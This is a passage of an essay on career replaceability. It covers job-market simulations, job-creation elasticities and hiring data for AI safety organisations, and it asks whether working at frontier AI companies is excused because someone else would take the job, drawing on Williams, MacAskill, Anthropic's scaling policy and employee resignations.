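Everyone in the middle cancels out, so Sophie adds the difference between her output and that of the person who drops out. Baseball statisticians similarly compare a player with the substitute a team could call up. The shortcut is only approximate when posts differ. In the table, it would give 10 − 6 = 4 instead of 3, because Ben achieves more in post A than in post B.

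A computer simulation shows how much the chain can matter by comparing a large field, where 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, with a small one, where 100 people compete for 10. Average talent is the same in both fields. In each of 10,000 runs, the program randomly sets each person's talent and each job's importance, gives the most important jobs to the most talented people, and picks one employed person from each field. Their jobs represent the positions open to someone choosing between the fields.

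| How the person estimates their impact | Runs in which they choose the large field |
|---|---|
| Their own output | 51% |
| Their output minus the next candidate's | 26% |
| Their output minus that of someone who would barely get a job in the field | 53% |
| Everyone's output with them minus everyone's output without them | 49% |

The last method is correct by definition. Comparing a person only with the next candidate favours the small field, because it has fewer talented people and the next candidate tends to be further behind. That gap matters much less when the next candidate can take another job in the field.

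The table shows only how often each method picks the large field, so two methods with similar percentages could still disagree in many individual runs. Counting only one's own output looks accurate in the table but did worse when both fields had 100 jobs, with 1,000 people competing in one and 200 in the other. It picked the more crowded field in 68 percent of runs, although that field was the better choice in only 57 percent. The simulation also assumes that employers always identify the best candidates and that people who get no job in either field achieve nothing.

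### How many jobs one more worker creates

We have so far assumed a fixed number of jobs, but employers may create more when workers are easier to find. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) uses supply and demand to work out how many more. One more person willing to work in a field pushes wages down very slightly. Some employers then hire more people, and some workers leave for other fields.

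Elasticities measure the size of these responses. Let D be the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when wages fall by 1 percent, and S the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls. Wages drop until new jobs and departures together make room for the extra person. The number of jobs that person creates is therefore

D / (D + S).

Many charity workers care enough about the work to stay when pay falls a little, so S is probably low. With D = 1.5 and S = 0.5, one more worker creates 0.75 of a job. Bankers can move more easily to consulting or accounting, so S is probably higher. With D = 0.5 and S = 2, one more banker creates 0.2 of a job. These values are illustrative, because economists have rarely measured both elasticities for a particular occupation.

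A fraction of a job makes sense only as an average. Most employers won't change their plans because of one applicant, but they would respond to a thousand. If a thousand extra workers lead to 500 extra jobs, each worker creates half a job on average, even though most of them change nothing individually.

In some licensed professions, an extra applicant adds almost no workers because a regulator or training body limits entry. In 2014 Britain had a nearly fixed number of training places for doctors each year, so another applicant to medical school would not have increased the number of doctors. The job market for qualified doctors was less restricted, and 80,000 Hours thought one more would create about half a job. Someone who qualified and then left medicine would therefore have reduced the number of working doctors by more than someone who never applied to medical school.

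The figure is close to one if an employer hires everyone who meets its standard and leaves posts empty when nobody does. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, gives the example of the trading firm Jane Street, which has one trader fewer if a qualified applicant goes elsewhere. In a comment on Kuhn's post, the researcher Paul Christiano objected that firms raise their standards as more good traders enter finance, because each additional trader earns them less. This is a good reason to expect a figure below one in the long run, even if the firm now hires every qualified applicant. Todd suggested a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets.

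The number of jobs is only part of a person's impact. The thousandth doctor in a country usually does less good than the tenth, because the earlier doctors have already treated the most urgent cases. The model also assumes all workers are equally skilled, so it leaves out the gains in quality that Sophie brought to posts A and B.

### The 2015 retraction

By 2015 Todd thought people were making too much of replaceability, the idea that someone else would take the job anyway. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* describes readers who used this idea to dismiss the harm a job might do, and others who concluded from it that they would achieve little at an excellent charity. Todd replied that the argument shows only that people's impact is smaller than it looks. If half of a large benefit would have happened without them, the other half is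 still a lot of good.

Todd also explained why the reduction might be small. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, or its first choice might be much better than its second. The runner-up might also do good work elsewhere. Todd apologised that 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that direct impact was typically near zero, and had been slow to correct the mistake once it knew people were misusing the idea. Todd feared this had put some people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself.

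Todd kept the basic idea and thought it gave some support to earning to give, since few people donate 30 percent or more of their income. But he thought there were stronger reasons to earn to give, namely that some people are unusually good at earning money and that donors can move their money to whatever cause needs it most. He recommended that people choosing between jobs ask each employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. Otherwise, he thought they should concentrate on whether the organisation does valuable work, whether they would be good at the job and what they would learn.

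Todd's 2026 book keeps that emphasis on being good at useful work, advising readers to "get good at something that helps others" (quoted in Publishers Weekly's review, *80,000 Hours*). In an interview with Qureshi (2026) about the book, Todd says that organisations working on AI risk and other large problems are short of people in operations, communications and policy. This matters for replaceability because someone who takes a job that employers struggle to fill is less likely to displace anyone.

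### Many applicants, empty posts

AI safety organisations receive many applications but still struggle to fill some jobs. Research fellowships, a common way into the field, are very selective. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied to its summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7 percent) received offers. Pivotal, another fellowship, typically accepts about 3 percent of applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 percent. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews with job seekers and organisations, reports 670 applications for a single post.

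MATS fellows are probably easy to replace. MATS made offers to 126 people and put another 63, whom mentors had ranked, on a waiting list. If someone declines, MATS can offer the place to a person its mentors have already assessed. The number of places depends largely on how many fellows the mentors can take, so an extra good applicant is unlikely to create one. A fellow can still add something by doing better work than the person on the waiting list would have done, and that person may find another useful position.

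But the number of applicants doesn't show how good the next candidate is. MATS had about 17 applicants for each offer, but mentors ranked only 1.5 people per offer. Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank twenty people. The same person may also apply to several programmes and count as a rejected applicant at each. Interviews on hiring give mixed evidence about quality. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people in a round who seemed ready for the next stage, while another organisation found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

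Those interviews also showed that posts stayed empty for months and that some employers preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. MATS found a likely reason when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired only people who could work with little help. Someone who meets that standard and takes a job may raise the number of filled posts by close to one.

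A senior researcher who can supervise others might add more than one job, because the organisation could then hire juniors it would otherwise have turned away. The supply-and-demand model leaves this out. Juniors are less likely to add a job. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years as AI took over more of it, so the alternative to hiring a junior may increasingly be an AI agent.

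### What employers think the runner-up is worth

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people from effective altruist organisations, not all of them in AI safety, to estimate how much money would compensate their organisation for hiring its second-choice candidate instead of its first, and how much for leaving the post empty.

| Average estimate | Junior post | Senior post |
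|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| A hire instead of an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| First figure as a share of the second | 33% | 31% |

On these averages, if an organisation's first choice declines and its second accepts, it still gets about two-thirds of the value of the hire. By taking the job, the first choice therefore adds about a third of what they seem to, before counting whatever the runner-up does elsewhere. In MacAskill's example, the organisation would keep nine-tenths of the value.

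The estimates are rough. Respondents found the questions difficult, and their answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few large answers could dominate the averages. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* concluded that mistakes had probably inflated similar estimates. The ratio may be more reliable than the dollar amounts if respondents exaggerated both answers to the same degree, but the survey can't show whether they did. Employers also rarely see how their second choice would have performed. The top scorer in a large hiring round has usually had some luck, so the true gap between the first and second choice is likely to be smaller than their scores suggest.

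The survey also suggests why a post with many applicants might stay empty. The median value of a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of hiring someone. Some employers may therefore gain little by hiring the runner-up.

Good candidates sometimes don't apply for a job because they assume they are replaceable. *Avoid the candidate bystander effect* reports that its author hears about once a week from someone who won't apply because a better person probably will, or because they would be only slightly better than the alternative. If every strong candidate thinks this way, none of them apply. Applicants can't know who else has applied, but once they have an offer they can ask the employer about the runner-up, and sometimes there isn't one.

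Employers can apply the same reasoning to the people they hire. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* points out that hiring someone who would do good work elsewhere adds only the difference between what they would achieve in the two jobs. Suppose the best candidate would achieve 10 units of good in the post or 7 at another charity, while the runner-up would achieve 9 in the post or 2 elsewhere. Hiring the best candidate produces 10 + 2 = 12, and hiring the runner-up produces 9 + 7 = 16. But the employer needs to know each candidate's other options to make this comparison, and candidates have a reason not to mention a good alternative if they expect it to count against them.

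## Does it matter that someone else would do the harmful work?

If someone else would have done a doctor's work, the doctor does less good than it seems. The same reasoning appears to excuse harmful work, because the harm would have happened anyway. People who worry about AI meet this argument when they consider a job at one of the frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Many of them think these companies could cause a catastrophe, and some conclude joining one would make no difference.

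Their argument has three premises:

1. If you turn the job down, the company will fill it anyway.
2. The person it hires will do about as much harm as you would have done.
3. Only the difference you make counts morally.

If all three are true, you do nothing wrong by taking the job. Evidence about hiring can help show whether the company would find someone else and how much harm that person would do, but not whether the difference is all that counts.

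### How much harm the replacement would do

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review last substantially updated in August 2024, gives two reasons to doubt that the harm would happen anyway. First, an employer that offers you a job has usually ranked you above the next candidate. Hiring rounds are imperfect, but an offer is still evidence that you would do the work better, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. Second, frontier companies pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of talent. If they are, an extra qualified applicant would increase the amount of work that gets done.

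Even a modest chance that a post would stay empty without you can matter more than the difference between the harm you would do in it and the harm your replacement would do. Suppose you would do 100 units of harm and your replacement would do 90. If the company is certain to fill the post, you add 10 units by taking it. If the post has a one in five chance of staying empty, you add 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 units in expectation.

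High pay is weaker evidence than it seems that AI workers are hard to replace, because companies may be competing for a few exceptional researchers while having plenty of adequate candidates for other jobs. Someone else would more plausibly do the job of a recruiter than that of a leading expert on training models. But even if OpenAI would have filled a post without you, taking it adds a worker to the industry if the runner-up then goes to Google DeepMind.

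80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important consideration. That seems too dismissive when an applicant knows who the runner-up is, but most applicants don't. Someone who can't estimate how much difference taking the job would make has no grounds for assuming that it would make none.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argues instead that one more researcher adds little to such a large field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would have enlarged the field by about 1/6,000. But even that share of the harm could be large. If the whole field's work raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected toll would be 80 million of the world's 8 billion people, and 1/6,000 of that is about 13,000. The adviser's main point is that the experience might help someone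 do far more for safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't rule it out.

Its advice depends on the role. It recommends some jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, such as safety research, policy work and protecting models from theft, and says people can do useful work in them even if the company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. It suggests avoiding jobs whose main effect is to speed up AI progress, including sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources as well as making models more powerful. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed.

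80,000 Hours has a conflict of interest as an adviser. It discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Safety work is replaceable too

Anyone who discounts the harm of a job because someone else would do it has to discount the benefits in the same way. If a company could easily fill a post on the team that trains its models, it may also easily fill one on the team that tests them for dangerous behaviour. An applicant who claims full credit for safety research but no blame for speeding up AI has to show that the company would struggle to replace safety researchers but not the people who train its models.

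Many jobs do both good and harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This gave them more control over their models, but it also made the models more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. Suppose you would produce 100 units of safety benefit and 40 units of harm from faster progress in a job. Your replacement, an equally good engineer who cares less about safety, would produce 60 units of benefit and the same 40 of harm.

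| How you count | Benefit | Harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything you do in the job | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Subtracting the replacement's harm only | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Subtracting the replacement's benefit and harm | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The correct figure is 40, not 100. That is still a reason to take the job, but only because the replacement would care less about safety. If the replacement cared just as much, you would add nothing, and almost any useful work elsewhere would be better.

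A worker's values matter most in jobs that involve discretion. Someone who decides whether a worrying test result should delay a release can make a large difference by taking it seriously, while someone who makes training runs 5 percent cheaper has the same effect whatever their motives. Senior safety posts may also be harder to fill, but nonprofits and governments also need the few people who qualify.

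### George, Schindler and Engels

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man named George who is offered a job at a factory that makes chemical weapons. George is morally opposed to chemical weapons, but if he refuses, someone else will take the job and pursue the work with far greater zeal. If all that matters is the difference his choice makes, George should accept, because fewer weapons will be made with him there. Williams thought that George's deepest commitments gave him a strong reason to refuse.

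Williams thought that consequences mattered. In another of his cases, Jim can save 19 people by killing one who would have been killed anyway, and Williams supposed that Jim probably should. But he objected to treating the answer as obvious, as if only the number of lives mattered.

MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George, but argues that most controversial jobs are different. He imagines Sophie working as an engineer for a petrochemical company and donating much of her salary. If she didn't take the job, someone else would, probably someone who cared less about climate change, so Sophie should cause no more emissions than they would. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill argues that even the people climate change hurts most would ask her to take it if they knew all this.

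MacAskill allows some jobs that leave particular people worse off. A trader who speculates on wheat may harm different people from those her replacement would have harmed. He thinks this can be acceptable if she doesn't intend the harm and either does less harm than her replacement or does much more good with her donations. Doing slightly more good isn't enough. He compares this to a wartime bombing, which would not be right if it killed 100 civilians to save 101.

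MacAskill also gives two historical examples. Oskar Schindler deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another owner would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Friedrich Engels worked at a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing, because the job served the cause he cared about.

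The example of Engels is a good answer to people who misunderstand their own commitments. If George's aim is for the world to have fewer chemical weapons, he should take the job. But if he is committed to not making them himself, he has made no mistake, and the example gives him no reason to change his mind.

Schindler is a poor model for most AI employees, because he did the harmful part of his job badly on purpose. An engineer who did that would have to deceive the company and would probably lose any influence there. 80,000 Hours notes that criticism is taken far more seriously when it comes from a high performer. Someone who hopes to change a company from within therefore has to be good at the job, and so may do more harm than whoever would have been hired instead.

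MacAskill doesn't defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, even if someone else would otherwise do the job. He thinks a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work, that it would discredit philanthropy, and that the moral reasons against it are much stronger. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, objects that replaceability itself doesn't rule out such work. A drug dealer can also say that someone else would sell the drugs, and Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, built houses and schools.

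In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests drawing the line at gross violations of people's rights. Replaceability could then excuse a banker who contributes indirectly to some harm, but not a hit man. The post's author replies with a case in which ten hit men each give a victim a dose of poison that is harmless alone, but the ten doses together are lethal. If an eleventh joins them, the victim would die even if any one of them stayed at home. No single hit man then makes a difference, but it is very hard to believe that none of them does anything wrong.

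This is a serious problem for the claim that only the difference a person makes counts. Thousands of people build frontier AI, and each could truthfully say that the work would go on without them. Unlike the hit men, they don't intend to kill anyone. But if their work has a real chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk, it doesn't clearly belong with the banker's under Chappell's distinction either.

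So two objections remain even if the replacement would do just as much harm. A person may be committed to not doing the work, as George is, and may share responsibility for what a group does together. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

Another objection is that a harmful job can change the character of the person who takes it. MacAskill accepts that colleagues can wear down a person's ideals, and suggests public pledges or legally binding donations as protection. 80,000 Hours warns that staff at AI companies may come to take the risks less seriously simply because their colleagues do, and that pay packages which reward staying make it harder to leave. This objection applies even if all that matters is the difference a person makes, because an employee who stops caring about safety becomes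 much like the replacement they were supposed to improve on.

### If we don't build it, someone less careful will

AI companies make a similar argument about themselves. In a passage quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic describes its existence as a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, so Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety.

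Anthropic used this reasoning on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had committed it to stop developing more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said it had hoped for a consensus on risks that the industry had not reached.

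Whether a careful company makes the world safer depends on how its rivals react and whether it stays careful. Suppose that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI determines how things turn out. If the careful company stays out, a rival builds it, with a probability b of catastrophe. If the careful company competes, it gets there first with probability p and causes a catastrophe with probability a. Otherwise the rival gets there first, with a risk b′ that competition may have raised. Competing reduces the danger only if

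pa + (1 − p)b′ < b.

Let b be 20 percent, a be 10 percent and p be one half. If competition raises the rival's risk to 25 percent, the total is 17.5 percent, and the careful company has helped. If it raises the rival's risk to 35 percent, the total is 22.5 percent, and the world would have been safer without the careful company. The same is true if the rival's risk is 25 percent but commercial pressure raises the careful company's own risk from 10 to 18 percent, for a total of 21.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a company can be more careful than its rivals and still increase the total risk.

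Anthropic hopes for a race to the top, which depends on rivals reacting to what it does, and there is some evidence that they do. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 safety policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted similar ones within a year or so. But companies that copy a competitor's safety policy are likely to respond to its faster models too, so Anthropic can't treat their speed as fixed. They might still ignore a pause, since a competitor that stops is no longer a threat. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, which gives companies more reason to weaken them again.

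By September 2026 Amodei was calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, but that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Altman's and Musk's responses suggest that rivals might slow down together. They don't show that rivals would have slowed down if Anthropic had stopped alone, and a chief executive can easily approve of a slowdown without acting on it.

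It is also uncertain whether Anthropic will stay more careful than other developers. Less careful developers do exist. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But companies' positions can change quickly. In the same index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and OpenAI took the lead on assessing risks. The institute's reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with openly admitting that it was giving up firm commitments, but says it will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. A company in a close race has strong incentives to find such arguments.

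*The MisAnthropic Statement* also centres on doubts about Anthropic's carefulness. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised and published it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

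*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include Jeff McMahan, a moral philosopher whose work on unintended harm MacAskill cites in his defence of controversial careers. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so signing doesn't imply a belief that AI is too dangerous to build. The statement challenges Anthropic's claim to be the careful company, and the case for competing fails without that claim. But it doesn't compare the present with a world in which Anthropic had never existed.

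Another signatory, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that one company might race more safely than the rest. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he is unsure what is right in that case, but says that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. That duty applies even if every claim about less careful rivals is true. Amodei has since gone some way towards meeting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic, though he still argues that how companies build AI matters, as well as whether they do.

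### People who joined, stayed and left

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and says no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he wouldn't need to believe that to work there, provided his own work did good.

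He argues mainly from what he could add, because he thinks his background suits him unusually well to this job. That is a better argument than that someone else would do the work anyway, though it is harder for an outsider to check. He acknowledges that he may lend Anthropic credibility it doesn't deserve, and that it may already employ too many of the people working on AI safety. He accepted shares in the company for now, despite the conflict of interest, partly to donate more and partly for his own security. In the comments, another Anthropic employee said that owning shares had very little effect on their judgement, but that their social environment and a stable, high-status job probably affected it.

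In an interview quoted in the same comments, Karnofsky, who also joined Anthropic, said he would not want to help build an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Other companies might stop and governments might act, or everyone might laugh and carry on. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement.

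Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years doing research there and at OpenAI. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports his view that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him but were still working there.

Anthropic could presumably hire another researcher to replace Coxon, but the replacement would not have produced the same warning. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk over the following days. Amodei called for a slowdown that same week, although he attributed his change of mind partly to how fast AI had advanced since the summer. On a newer page, 80,000 Hours tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence which may soon disappear,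 and gives examples of people who used it inside OpenAI or after leaving. Coxon had that influence because he had taken the jobs, so the research he did there counts against the good his warning did. Few people who resign can expect nearly as large an audience.
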